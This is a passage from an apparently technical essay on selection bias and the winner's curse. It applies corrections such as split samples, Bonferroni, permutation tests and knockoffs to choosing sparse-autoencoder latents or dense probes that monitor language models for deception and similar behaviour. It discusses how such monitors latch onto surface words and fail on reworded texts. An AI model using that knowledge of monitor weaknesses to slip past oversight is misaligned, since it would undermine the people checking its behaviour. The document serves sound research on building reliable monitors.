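Genetics comes closest to measuring selection bias on its own. Publishing a paper doesn't change anyone's DNA, so reactions to publication don't affect the results. Drawing the discovery and test groups from the same population also removes most of the distribution shift. To measure that shift, researchers could test the same variants, without choosing them again, in two new groups of equal size, one with the original ancestry and one with a different ancestry.

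For Google Flu Trends, the correlation rose from 0.90 to 0.97 on the held-out weeks, so the first comparison shows no loss. This suggests that most of the later error came from changes in the outbreaks and in how people searched. Selection may still have inflated the original score, because one flu season can be easier to track than another.

The effect of selection is harder to isolate in finance because new returns arrive only as time passes. McLean and Pontiff had no fresh data from the original years, so the first fall they measured, 26%, can include selection, changes in the market and early trading on the finding. A researcher could isolate selection by setting aside randomly chosen months before the search, but only if they didn't already know what happened in those months. McLean and Pontiff also compared predictors within the same month, which helps to isolate the effect of publication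 because a change that affects all predictors equally cancels out.

Sometimes researchers lack the data for these comparisons and have to rely on a statistical model. *Genome-Wide Association Study in Two Cohorts*, another study of mice, found that none of its loci for physical activity replicated, even though simulations based on the original effects gave them an almost 100% chance of reaching the 5% level. The researchers then fitted two models to the pairs of results. The first accounted only for the winner's curse, and the second also let a locus's true effect differ between the two studies. If the first model predicts many more replications than occurred and the second predicts about the right number, differences between the studies are the likelier explanation for the shortfall beyond what the winner's curse accounts for. The second model can't show whether those differences came from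 the animals, the equipment or how the laboratories handled the mice.

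## Correcting the winner's score

The geneticists tested their winners on a second group of people. An engineer with a single set of labelled texts can do something similar by splitting the set before looking at any scores. The engineer searches one part, fixes the winner and its sign, and scores it once on the other part. This score is unbiased regardless of how the true values are spread or how the candidates' errors are correlated.

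The two parts also have to be independent of each other. Texts from the same conversation should all go in the same part, because otherwise the winner can do well on the second part through a quirk it shares with the first. The test score applies only to the frozen latent. If the engineer then repeats the search on all the texts and installs the new winner, that may be a different latent, which nobody has tested.

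### What a split costs

Splitting the texts makes both the choice and the test noisier. Searching 50 texts instead of 100 raises the standard error of a useless latent's AUROC from 0.058 to 0.082. The best of 32,768 useless latents then scores about 0.83 on the selection half, up from 0.74 on the full set, so a good latent is harder to find. Another latent would almost never outscore one with a true AUROC of 0.9 in a search on 100 texts, but would do so in roughly one search in ten on 50. Among the latents that differ slightly, the winner's expected true AUROC falls from 0.56 to 0.54.

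A latent with a true AUROC of 0.54 will usually score between 0.38 and 0.70 on the other 50 texts. This estimate is unbiased but too imprecise to distinguish a weak latent from a useless one. Moving more texts into this half would make the estimate more precise but the choice of latent less reliable.

Andrews and colleagues criticize splitting because a winner chosen on only part of the data varies more from sample to sample, and an estimate based on the rest ignores information in the first part. They developed estimates for the winner chosen on the first part that use some of that information and outperform the conventional split-sample estimates.

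If more labels are available, the engineer can work out in advance how many the test needs. For a score near chance and equal classes, the formula for the standard error gives

number of texts ≈ 1 / (3 × standard error²).

A 95% margin of error is 1.96 standard errors. A margin of ±0.05 therefore needs a standard error of 0.0255, which takes about 510 fresh texts. Better latents need fewer texts because their scores vary less. The table assumes that the two classes are the same size and that their readings follow bell curves of the same width.

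| True AUROC | Texts for ±0.10 | Texts for ±0.05 | Texts for ±0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 130 | 510 | 3,200 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 410 | 2,600 |
| 0.8 | 75 | 290 | 1,800 |
| 0.9 | 35 | 140 | 860 |

Suppose a monitor must have an AUROC of at least 0.7, and the engineer expects it to reach 0.8. With 75 texts, the margin of error would be ±0.10, so the interval would lie entirely above 0.7 only if the measured score exceeded 0.8, which would happen about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 150 texts.

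Adding honest texts can't fully make up for a shortage of deceptive ones. When the score is near chance, a margin of error of ±0.05 requires about 130 deceptive texts, even with unlimited honest ones.

### Testing whether any candidate beats chance

The engineer can also search all 100 texts and demand a higher score from the winner. A single useless latent has a 5% chance of scoring above about 0.6. The Bonferroni correction divides that 5% by the number of candidates, which allows each of the 32,768 latents a false-alarm chance of about 1.5 in a million. The chance of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so it is at most 5% however the latents are correlated. On a bell curve, 1.5 in a million corresponds to 4.67 standard errors, so the threshold is

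0.5 + 4.67 × 0.058 = 0.77.

For testing whether any latent works at all, a Bonferroni test on all 100 texts can be much better than splitting them. Suppose one latent has a true AUROC of 0.8 and the rest are useless. On all 100 texts, it passes the Bonferroni threshold about 75% of the time. If the engineer splits the texts, the latent has to have the highest AUROC on the first half and then score above 0.64 on the second. It would almost certainly pass on the second half, but it ranks highest on the first only about a third of the time.

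The engineer can improve the split by freezing the ten best latents instead of one. Each of them then needs an AUROC of about 0.71 on the second half, because the correction is for only ten candidates. The good latent is among the ten and passes about 60% of the time. Choosing the best of the ten inflates its score again, though by much less than choosing from 32,768.

Bonferroni is too strict when candidates overlap. If the 32,768 latents are really 4,096 different ones in eight identical copies each, a threshold of about 0.745 would be enough to keep the false-alarm rate at 5%, but the correction still demands 0.77. A permutation test adapts to the overlap:

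1. Run the full search with the real labels and record the highest AUROC.
2. Shuffle the labels among the texts, leaving each text's readings as they are.
3. Repeat the full search with the shuffled labels, including every step that uses them, such as choosing each latent's sign. Record the highest AUROC, whichever latent it belongs to.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are, say, 999 shuffled maxima.
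5. Count the shuffled maxima that are at least as high as the real one, add 1, and divide by 1,000. This is the p-value.

If 19 of the shuffled maxima equal or exceed the real one, the p-value is 20/1,000, or 0.02. Shuffling preserves the correlations among the latents, so the threshold is lower when the latents are more correlated. If the errors of every pair of latents had a correlation of 0.5, the threshold would be about 0.74. The test takes little compute because the language model doesn't have to process the texts again.

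The test assumes that every assignment of labels to texts would be equally likely if the latents were useless. This assumption fails when, for example, ten texts come from one conversation and share a label. The engineer should then shuffle labels between whole conversations, not individual texts.

A significant result from either test is evidence that some candidate predicts the label, but it doesn't show how well. Among the latents that differ slightly, the winner passes the Bonferroni threshold in roughly half of searches, although its expected true AUROC is only 0.56. Economists use related tests to check whether any of several strategies beats a benchmark. Andrews and colleagues describe their work as addressing the complementary question of how good the apparent best strategy is.

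### Conditional and hybrid estimates

Bayesian shrinkage corrects the winner's score using a prior or the spread of all the scores. Andrews and colleagues avoid a prior by working out the distribution of the winner's score given that it won.

Suppose two probes have independent errors, each with a standard error of 0.03, and the first wins with a score of 0.80 to the second's 0.77. The first could not have won with a score below 0.77, so its score comes from a bell curve cut off below that point. The conditional estimate is 0.79, the true value that would put the median of this truncated curve at 0.80. Over repeated samples in which the first probe wins, this estimate is too high as often as it is too low. The endpoints of a confidence interval are the true values that would make a score of 0.80 unusually high or unusually low under the same truncation.

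| Runner-up's score | Conditional estimate for the winner | Hybrid estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 0.797 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The last row shows that the conditional method can overcorrect when the top two scores are nearly tied. If the winner's true value were 0.80, its score would usually be well above the cutoff of 0.797. A score only just above the cutoff therefore suggests a much lower true value, and the method lowers the estimate by 0.21. Yet when two such probes are equally good, the winner's score is too high by only 0.017 on average. The method's estimates are too high as often as they are too low, but an individual estimate can be absurd. Near-ties are the usual case in a search through thousands of similar latents, where the winner's measured lead over the runner-up averages only about a quarter of a standard error.

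The hybrid method limits how far the estimate can fall. It first builds intervals wide enough to contain the true values of all the candidates at once, with a very small chance of error (0.5% in the hybrid column). It then applies the conditional method, but only considers true values inside the winner's interval. At that error rate, the estimate can't fall by more than about three standard errors. The guarantee is weaker than the conditional method's, because hybrid intervals have the promised accuracy only on average over the possible winners, not for each one separately.

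Andrews and colleagues applied their corrections to an experiment on charitable giving that tested different offers to match donations. The corrected estimates for the best offer were below the conventional confidence interval. They also simulated a search for neighbourhoods with high economic mobility and found that a common form of shrinkage reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. They attribute the remaining bias to the true values not following the bell curve that this form of shrinkage assumes.

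The method assumes that the errors are normally distributed and that the analyst knows their sizes and correlations. Andrews and colleagues proved that estimates of these sizes and correlations work in large samples. The engineer would have to estimate the correlations among 32,768 latents from only the 100 texts used for the search, which makes the assumption doubtful.

### The zoom correction

Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, proposed intervals that need less information. They require only a limit on how often each candidate's error exceeds a given size. The errors can be correlated in any way, and the analyst doesn't need to know how.

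A Bonferroni interval for the winner allows for every candidate, including those with no realistic chance of winning. The zoom correction focuses on the candidates that could realistically have won. In its simpler version, the analyst starts with the lowest-scoring candidate and checks whether it is far enough behind the winner. If so, the analyst drops it, uses a small part of the permitted error rate and recalculates the interval for the remaining candidates. The process stops at the first candidate too close to drop. If only the winner remains, the interval is almost as narrow as an ordinary one. The lower side of the interval is at least as long as the upper side, which makes sense because selection pushes the winner's score upwards.

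For the lower end, the engineer can drop a candidate only if its gap to the winner exceeds four times the current margin of error. With 32,768 latents and 100 texts, the Bonferroni margin is about 0.28, so the gap would have to exceed 1.1. AUROCs can differ by at most 1, so the zoom correction gives the same lower end as Bonferroni. A winner scoring 0.77 gets a lower limit of 0.49, which doesn't rule out chance. With 1,000 texts and one latent at 0.9 among useless ones, the engineer could drop nearly all the others, and the margin would shrink from about 0.09 to 0.04.

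Zrnic and Fithian compared the widths of 90% intervals in simulations with 10, 100 and 1,000 candidates. Conditional intervals were often very wide, and their width varied greatly from one sample to the next. Hybrid intervals were generally about as wide as zoom intervals, but were wider when there were many candidates. Zrnic and Fithian also cite a proof by Kivaranovic and Leeb that the average width of conditional intervals is infinite.

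Zrnic and Fithian also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed language models. They didn't use the conditional and hybrid methods there because the models' scores depend on one another in complicated ways. The zoom interval for the top model's win rate was narrower than the Bonferroni interval. The same approach also gives a list of models that could have the highest true win rate. This list had nine models with the Bonferroni correction and six with the zoom correction.

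### When a correction makes the estimate worse

A correction can add noise that outweighs the bias it removes, as *Valuing Winners* found for clear winners. The paper tested corrections in simulated trials of two options with 20 to 100 participants, repeating each setup 20,000 times. The true gap between the options ranged from zero to one standard deviation of individual outcomes.

Cross-fitting gave the least biased estimate of the winner's own value for ties and small to moderate gaps. It splits the data in half, chooses on the first half and tests on the second, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. Every observation is used for both purposes, but the halves may pick different winners, and then the average describes neither. Cross-fitting was also noisy. For ties, shrinkage or the bootstrap gave the smallest squared errors. The bootstrap draws many new samples from the data,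 repeats the selection in each and subtracts the average inflation. For gaps of 0.8 standard deviations or more, the paper recommends leaving the estimate uncorrected.

One version of the bootstrap can overcorrect because it draws samples much smaller than the original. Small samples have theoretical advantages when candidates are tied and the data set is very large. But with 100 participants, the most aggressive setting in the study draws only seven at a time. Averages from so few people are nearly four times as noisy, so the winner's curse inflates the top score far more than it did in the original sample. Subtracting that larger inflation can push the winner's estimate below its true value.

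Splitting the data can also make the choice less accurate. With 50 people per option and a gap of 0.2 standard deviations, an analyst who uses all the data picks the worse option 16% of the time. With half the data, this rises to 24%. At a gap of 0.8, either method picks the better option more than 99% of the time. An analyst can avoid this drop in accuracy by using all the data to choose and correcting only the forecast.

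The same pattern appeared when the paper matched its simulations to data from Optimizely, a platform for testing versions of web pages. The simulations had two to ten versions and 5,700 visitors in total, and 82% of the versions had no effect. Choosing the version with the highest raw score gave the lowest regret at every number of versions. Cross-fitting was the least biased method with few versions, but shrinkage and the bootstrap became more competitive as the number grew. These results can't show which correction is best for a search over 32,768 latents, because the simulations had at most ten versions.

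The evidence on intervals is less consistent. *Valuing Winners* found hybrid intervals wider than necessary and favoured its own new method, while Zrnic and Fithian consider the hybrid method usually the most powerful when the errors follow bell curves with known correlations. The comparisons used different numbers of candidates and different kinds of data, and each came from researchers proposing a competing method.

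### When a model stands in for the outcomes

All these corrections assume that each candidate's score is unbiased before selection. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines a common situation in which this is false. The candidates are policies, which are rules for deciding what to do for each person, such as which discount to offer a customer. Past data show only what happened under the decision actually made, so analysts often use a model to predict what would have happened under other decisions, and then score the policy with those predictions.

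Their simplest example has one adjustable setting, running from 0 to 1. Suppose the benefit rises steadily to 100 at a setting of 0.99, then falls to zero at 1. An analyst with unlimited data fits a straight line starting at zero. The line fits well almost everywhere, with a typical error of about 6, but it keeps rising all the way to 1, so the analyst picks that setting and predicts a benefit of 99.5. The true benefit there is zero.

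Splitting the data doesn't help here, because a second sample would produce the same line and the same false prediction. In the ordinary winner's curse, the winner's error comes from chance, so new data don't repeat it. Here the error comes from a misspecified model, one with the wrong form, and the search has found the setting where that error is largest. Running a trial at a setting of 1 would expose the mistake.

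Even a model of the right form can fail this way. Analysts often use regularization, which pulls a model's coefficients towards zero to keep them stable. Suppose employment depends on a refugee's education and not at all on where they live, but nearly all past refugees went to city B. In the data, an effect of education everywhere looks almost the same as an effect in city B alone, so a regularized model attributes about half the effect to each. It then predicts a benefit from sending less educated refugees to city A. Every split of the data has the same imbalance, so each produces nearly the same mistake.

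For latents, splitting the data works if the second half has correct labels, because the search did not use those labels. It can fail if a language model labels both halves. If that model mistakes evasive answers for deceptive ones, the search may pick a latent that detects evasiveness, and the latent will score just as well on the second half.

To see how common model-based scoring is, Bastani and colleagues searched ten years of the journal *Management Science*. A language model screened the titles and abstracts of 875 papers, and the researchers then read the 111 that looked relevant. They found 55 that estimated a model from data, used it to optimize a decision and reported the improvement. All but two used a model to calculate that improvement, and 35 used exactly the same model to choose the policy and to score it. Only four trained a separate evaluation model on held-out data. The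 most common justification, given in 25 papers, was that the model predicted accurately. The survey shows that the method is common in this journal, but it doesn't show how many of the reported gains were false.

Bastani and colleagues then simulated matching refugees to 43 American locations to increase employment. They copied the setting of an algorithm that Kirk Bansak and others published in 2018, but arranged the outcomes so that no matching could beat random assignment. Scoring the algorithm's matches with its own model still produced an apparent gain of about 60%. Published estimates of the gain for real refugees ranged from 22% to 75%. Scoring with models trained on resampled data reduced the false gain for only some types of model.

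Inverse probability weighting does not use the model. It uses only the refugees who went where the new policy would have sent them, and gives more weight to those who were unlikely to be sent there. The estimate is unbiased if the original assignment was random with known probabilities, but the method discards most of the data. If all 43 locations were equally likely, it would use only about 23 of 1,000 refugees. In the simulation, the estimates were too noisy to be useful. A related method keeps the model's predictions but corrects them with the observed outcomes, which can reduce the noise without bringing back the bias.

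Bastani and colleagues stress that their simulation doesn't prove that the real matching algorithms fail. After they shared their criticism privately, *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026) re-evaluated refugee matching in the United States with both of these methods. The estimated gains were similar in size under every method and statistically significant in most cases. The original scoring method could have shown a large gain even if none existed, but in this case estimates that use the observed outcomes also support a real gain.

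## Choosing one internal feature of a language model to monitor

People choose a feature of a language model to monitor through a search much like the one through 32,768 latents in earlier sections. They label some texts as one of two classes, run them through the model, score every latent of a sparse autoencoder on how well it separates the classes, and set an alarm on the highest-scoring latent.

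Some researchers score latents by AUROC and others by Cohen's d, which is the difference between a latent's average readings in the two classes, divided by the typical spread of its readings within a class. By convention, a d of 0.8 counts as large. But with 50 texts per class, the standard error of d is about 0.2, so if readings followed bell curves, the best of 32,768 useless latents would have a d of about 0.86 on average.

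The ranking is the largest selection in this procedure, but there are others.

| Step | Choice | When it adds selection |
|---|---|---|
| Set up the search | A layer of the model and an autoencoder | If someone tries several and keeps the one with the best latent |
| Summarize each text | A latent's highest, average or last reading | If someone compares them on the labelled texts |
| Rank the latents | One latent out of thousands | Always |
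| Set the alarm | The latent's sign and a threshold | If the same texts decide them |
| Read the texts with the highest readings | Whether the latent makes sense | If a puzzling winner gives way to the runner-up |

Trying three ways of summarizing a text at each of twelve layers would increase the number of candidates from 32,768 to about 1.2 million. If the candidates were all independent, the highest AUROC that a useless one reached by chance on 100 texts would rise from 0.74 to about 0.78. They overlap heavily, so the real increase would be smaller. The last step is harder to count, because nobody knows how many latents a reader would have rejected before finding one that looked right.

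### A network that has learned nothing

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotional content. The analysis had tested a great many places without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on BERT, an older language model, with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the activations over each sentence. They split each layer's activations into principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and checked whether each component correlated with the sentence's sentiment, positive or negative. Some correlations were significant at the 5% level. A simple probe trained on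 the activations also predicted sentiment better than chance in cross-validation.

With 300 sentences, a correlation of 0.11 is enough for significance at the 5% level. If the researchers had tested 600 useless components, about 30 would have reached that threshold by chance. A Bonferroni correction for 600 tests would raise the threshold to more than 0.2, and the researchers expect the correlations they found to fail such a correction.

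The same correction doesn't explain away the probe's accuracy, which may be entirely real. A network with random weights still gives each word its own fixed list of numbers, so the average over a sentence depends on the words in it. A probe can therefore learn that sentences containing "awful" tend to be negative, which would also be true of new reviews. Its accuracy wouldn't show that the network had learned anything about sentiment.

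Researchers can test that conclusion by running the same analysis on the trained network and on a copy with random weights. If the trained network's probe were right 85% of the time and the random network's 70%, only the 15-point difference could be credited to training. The paper reports that this kind of test, when used on probes, removes some false discoveries and makes the remaining effects much smaller. It also suggests other comparisons, such as with a partly trained version of the same model, which would show whether a result depends on the later stages of training.

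Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. Heap and colleagues found latents that looked interpretable in randomly initialized networks, so a latent with a sensible-looking description may reflect only the words in the text. This matters less to an engineer who only needs a working alarm, but if a random network does as well as the trained one, a simple word count might too.

### Knockoffs

The Bonferroni and permutation tests show whether the best latent beats luck. An engineer may instead want a list of all the latents that help to predict the label, and be willing to accept a few useless ones among them. The false discovery rate is the share of useless latents on such a list, averaged over repeated samples. Model-X knockoffs are a way to limit it. They compare each latent with a fake copy that behaves like the original but has no connection of its own to the labels:

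1. Estimate how the latents' readings vary together, without looking at the labels.
2. Generate a copy of every latent by mixing the real readings and adding random noise. The copies must be so similar to the originals that swapping any latent with its copy would leave the overall pattern of readings unchanged.
3. Train one model to predict the label from the real latents and the copies together.
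4. For each latent, compute W, the size of its weight in the model minus the size of its copy's weight.
5. Find the lowest threshold t at which (1 + the number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (the number with W ≥ t) is no higher than the target rate, and keep the latents with W ≥ t.

A latent that adds nothing to the prediction is no more useful to the model than its copy, so its W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of useless latents above t should therefore be about the same as the number below −t. The engineer can't see which latents above t are useless, but can estimate how many are by counting the latents below −t. The extra 1 in the formula makes the guarantee hold in small samples.

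In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) applied this method to Pythia-70M, a very small language model, using 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The autoencoder had 32,768 latents, too many for the first step, so Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average readings. This cut did not use the labels, so it did not favour latents that matched them by luck. With a target rate of 10%, the method then kept 129 of the 512. At most 11 latents can have had a W below minus the threshold, because (1 + 11)/129 is 9.3% and a twelfth would have raised it above 10%.

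Enkhbayar suggests that researchers could report that at most 10% of the 129 latents are false discoveries, but the 10% is an average over repeated samples, and the share in any one list can be higher. The guarantee also depends on the copies being realistic. Enkhbayar generated them from a bell curve, while a typical latent is exactly zero on most texts and positive on a few. One of the strongest latents on the list fired on only 5% of the sentences. A bell-curve copy of it would almost never be exactly zero and would often be negative, so the two would be easy to tell apart. The copies do match the latents' averages and correlations, which may be enough for a simple model, but Enkhbayar did not test this.

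The list also provides little evidence of how well any of these latents would work as an alarm. The only accuracy the paper reports is 77.4%, measured on the sentences used to train the classifier, and the paper gives two different accounts of which latents the classifier used. The method does not correct the highest-scoring latent's score for selection bias either.

Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% of the 512 latents are noise or spurious correlations. That doesn't follow, for several reasons:

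- The method looks for latents that add something to the others. If two latents carry the same information, the model may need only one of them, though either might make a good alarm.
- Enkhbayar gave all the copies the same degree of independence from their originals. If some of the 512 latents nearly duplicate one another, this has to be very small, and even useful latents become hard to tell from their copies.
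- The results themselves suggest that the method missed some. W was positive for 332 latents, so it was negative for at most 180. Useless latents should split evenly, which leaves an excess of about 150 positive ones that were probably useful. Only about 117 of the 129 latents on the list should be.

The method also never tested the 32,256 latents that Enkhbayar dropped at the start. A latent that fires only on a rare sign of deception would probably have been among them, because its average reading would be low.

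### Winners that detect the wrong thing

With enough labelled texts, luck becomes a minor problem, and the selected feature does separate the two classes. It may still be useless for monitoring the behaviour the classes were meant to represent.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, examined latents that seemed to detect reasoning. They compared texts containing step-by-step reasoning with ordinary web text and kept the 100 latents with the highest Cohen's d, in each of 22 configurations that varied the model, layer and reasoning texts. In the main configurations, the top 100 had an average d between 0.68 and 1.04. With 1,000 texts in each class, the top 100 of 16,384 latents with no true difference between the classes would average only about 0.13. Selection can therefore explain very little of the observed effect, and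 the latents would almost certainly do about as well on fresh texts from the same sources.

Ma and colleagues then identified the tokens (words or parts of words) that each latent responded to most, and inserted a few of them into ordinary web text. This raised the readings of 45% to 90% of the latents, depending on the configuration. Those figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried several ways of inserting the tokens and classified each latent by the strongest effect. But in the main configurations, 23 to 66 of the 100 latents showed a large effect (d of at least 0.8), and effects of that size are much harder to explain by picking the best of a few attempts.

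For the latents that did not respond, a language model proposed what each one might be detecting. It then wrote texts without reasoning that should activate the latent, and reworded the reasoning texts so that they should not. It had up to ten attempts per latent. None of the 248 latents tested met the researchers' definition of a genuine reasoning feature. Their high scores came at least partly from phrases such as "Let's break down", which are common in texts with reasoning but can appear anywhere. The result doesn't show that all 248 would fail as monitors, because the definition is strict and a persistent search would find some mistakes in almost any monitor.

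The researcher needs texts that contain reasoning without the usual phrases, and texts that use those phrases but contain no reasoning. More texts from the same sources would not fix the problem, just as more data from ordinary winters would not have fixed Google Flu Trends.

A smaller study shows how a single word can give the top-ranked latent an impressive score. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) looked for latents that predict when GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, will make a mistake. The model had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary. It failed on 61 of 300 prompts. Among 24,576 latents, the one with the largest difference between failures and successes had a d of 2.93 and an AUROC of 0.839. The best of that many useless latents would average less than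 0.7 on these prompts.

An online catalogue describes this latent as responding to cryptographic keys. In 45 of the prompts, the object that changed hands was "the keys", and the model failed on 42 of those. The latent barely activated on prompts about other objects, so it would rarely raise an alarm there, although the model still failed on 7.5% of them. Searching each prompt for the word "keys" would have caught 42 of the 61 failures with 3 false alarms, giving an AUROC of 0.838, which is about as good as the winning latent.

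Moghadasi and Ghaderi also switched the latent off for the 45 prompts. If it had been causing the mistakes, the model should have improved, but it went from three right answers to two. When they repeated the search on five sets of prompts, including the original, this latent came first only once. Three others from the original top ten, whose d values ranged from 2.66 to 2.93, came first in the other sets. Using all ten latents together gave an AUROC of 0.837, no better than using one, so they probably all carried the signal of the same word. The model had trouble with "the keys" in every set, even though the top latent changed.

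### A perfect score on an easy test

In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) went further and evaluated ten chosen latents as monitors. Munigety used the same model and task but trained a small autoencoder with 1,024 latents on prompts from the task itself. For each of 16 names, at least one latent gave a high reading when that person received the object and a low reading when that person gave it. The ten most selective latents all had an AUROC of 1.00 as monitors for "the model is about to answer with this name".

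The test was easy. It used 50 prompts in which the person received the object and 200 that didn't contain the name, so a text search for the name would also have scored 1.00. A harder test would have included prompts in which the person gave the object away. The latents might well have passed it, since they respond so differently to the two roles, but their AUROC on the easy test doesn't show that.

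Munigety then changed the prompts in three ways:

| Change | What happened |
|---|---|
| New places and objects | AUROC stayed at 1.00, and false alarms rose from 1% to 3% |
| A reworded sentence | AUROC stayed at 1.00, and false alarms rose from 1% to 4% |
| Names not used in the search | Other latents gave the strongest response to every new name |

The false-alarm rates are averages over five of the latents. They can rise while the AUROC stays the same because the AUROC depends only on the order of the readings. If the readings on negative examples rise but stay below those on positive examples, more negative readings cross a fixed threshold without changing the AUROC.

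Rewording the prompts also roughly halved the effect of switching a latent off. In the original prompts, switching one off weakened the model's preference for the right name by an average of 0.89 on the model's internal scale, compared with only 0.42 in the reworded prompts. The latents still detected the names, but the model seemed to rely on them less. A latent that works well for monitoring may therefore be a poor way to change what the model does.

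The most selective latents were not the most influential either. One had readings 321 times as high for a receiver as for a giver, but switching it off had one of the smallest effects of the ten. Munigety reports a correlation of −0.56 between selectivity and influence. With only ten latents, that could easily be due to chance. It would have to be stronger than about −0.63 to be significant at the 5% level.

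### One latent or a dense probe

In many autoencoders, a latent's value is a weighted sum of the model's activations, with negative results set to zero, so a single latent is a kind of probe. The autoencoder's training sets the latent's weights without using the labels, and the engineer then chooses from a fixed set of latents. Training a dense probe instead fits one weight per activation to the labels.

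Both methods can overfit. With 100 texts and 768 activations, a dense probe can usually separate the two classes perfectly even if the labels are random, so its training score doesn't show whether it will work on new texts. Choosing one of 32,768 latents is more restrictive, but the latent with the best training score can still fail on new texts, so a fair comparison requires texts that neither method has used.

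Moghadasi and Ghaderi trained classifiers to predict GPT-2's mistakes from different numbers of latents and from the raw activations, and compared them by cross-validation.

| Inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Best latent | 0.839 |
| Best 10 latents | 0.837 |
| Best 50 latents | 0.920 |
| Best 100 latents | 0.927 |
| All 24,576 latents | 0.933 |
| 768 raw activations | 0.929 |

The raw activations did much better than the best latent and about as well as the best 100, even though the researchers appear to have ranked the latents on all 300 prompts before making the folds, which would favour the chosen latents over the raw activations. The comparison covers one small model and one task, and the classifiers probably learned largely to detect the word "keys".

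A chosen set of latents should also do better than a random set. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, compared the two on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, using two models from Google's Gemma 3 family. They adapted HalluSAE, a published method that picks 100 latents by how strongly each pushes the model towards or away from the right answer, then trains a classifier on them to predict wrong answers. As a control, they trained the classifier on random sets of 100 latents that were active on the same questions. On test questions not used in the selection, the chosen latents had an average AUROC of 0.775 and the random ones 0.761.

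Selection therefore added only 0.014. Most of the information about wrong answers was available from almost any hundred active latents, which suggests that the model spreads it widely. Without the random sets for comparison, a classifier's score of 0.775 would look like evidence that the method had found the latents responsible for mistakes. The experiment didn't test a single chosen latent against a single random one. The gap there would probably be larger, because one random latent is unlikely to predict much.

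Nourbakhsh and colleagues also checked whether the latents depended on surface features, such as the layout of the prompt or the letter of the right answer. A latent failed the check in a given setting if it ranked in the top fifth on at least one of four measures. Of the 711 latents that HalluSAE's classifiers used, 95.5% failed in every setting where the method had picked them. This is weaker evidence of dependence on surface features than it seems, because about 59% of all latents would fail in a given setting if the measures were unrelated.

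The researchers' own method, which filtered out such latents, did slightly better against its controls. They changed the chosen latents one at a time while the model processed the question and answer options. This corrected 0.19% of the wrong answers, compared with 0.06% for random latents. When they changed the latents at the last token of the prompt instead, the chosen latents shifted the model's preferences less than random ones did.

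### Choosing first and testing afterwards

Selection can also bias a comparison between latents and dense probes. If a researcher reports the best of several methods on each data set, adding another method can raise the average score but never lower it.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) avoided this bias. For each data set, they used validation data to choose the best method from a collection of ordinary probes, then measured only that method on test data. They repeated this after adding probes based on sparse autoencoders to the collection. A real advantage from the autoencoders should have raised the test scores. They tried conditions in which autoencoders might be expected to help, including very few labels, very unequal classes, wrong labels and a shift in the data. Autoencoder probes did best on some data sets, but adding them to the collection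 did not consistently improve test scores.

The same approach works for a single latent. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) introduced autoencoders that read the average activation over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens, whereas ordinary ones read each token separately. They searched 65,536 latents for a latent to detect each of five kinds of reasoning, such as planning or backtracking (giving up on one approach and trying another). They selected latents on one part of the data and confirmed them on a separate part, where they also used ordinary text to set the alarm threshold. They fixed both the latent and the threshold before testing them on held-out passages.

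They also tested the frozen latents on rewritten passages. Some kept the reasoning but removed telltale words such as "wait", while others kept the words but removed the reasoning. On backtracking without the telltale words, the latent from one of the new autoencoders caught 66% of passages, while those from two ordinary autoencoders caught less than 5%. The rewritten passages didn't influence the choice of latent or threshold, so those choices can't have inflated these figures. Backtracking is only one of the five kinds of reasoning, and the gap may be smaller for the others. On the original passages, one of the ordinary autoencoders did best.

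This result partly answers Ma and colleagues, who tested only ordinary autoencoders. But a latent that misses a third of the reworded passages would probably also fail their definition of a reasoning feature, since they would need only a few such misses to reject it. The latent could still be useful as an alarm.

### When a single latent is a reasonable choice

A single latent is easiest to justify when someone picks it before scoring anything. If an engineer finds a latent described in the catalogue as detecting false statements and tests only that one, there is no selection to correct for. With 100 evenly split texts, the latent has to beat an AUROC of about 0.6 instead of 0.77. This holds only if the description came from other texts and the engineer doesn't move on to a second latent without reporting the failure of the first.

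Monitoring one latent can also make sense after a search, if the frozen latent does about as well as a dense probe on fresh data. The engineer then loses little accuracy and can inspect the monitor more easily. In the GPT-2 study, the catalogue's description of the winner pointed to the word "keys". A dense probe relying on the same word would have been just as misleading, but its 768 weights would not have hinted at the problem. The engineer should still test the description on texts designed to prove it wrong.

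Saving computation is a weaker argument for the latent, because a dense probe also needs only one weighted sum per reading. A shortage of labels isn't a good reason by itself either, because Kantamneni and colleagues found no consistent advantage for latents when labels were scarce. If the dense probe is clearly better on fresh data, the engineer can use it for the alarm and keep the latent to help explain why the alarm went off.

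## Choosing a probe's layer, direction and alarm threshold

An engineer who trains a dense probe doesn't have to search thousands of latents, but still has to choose the training texts, layer, tokens to read, training method and alarm threshold. Trying several versions and keeping the best is again choosing among candidates.

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) compared five kinds of probe for detecting deception, flattery and high-stakes situations in Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B. The probes differed in their training method and in how they combined the readings from a text's tokens, for example by averaging them or using only the last one. Trying all five at each of the model's 32 layers would give 160 candidates for each behaviour, before any choice of sign or threshold. The best layer and way of combining tokens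 depended on the behaviour and the data, so an engineer can't simply copy settings from another study.

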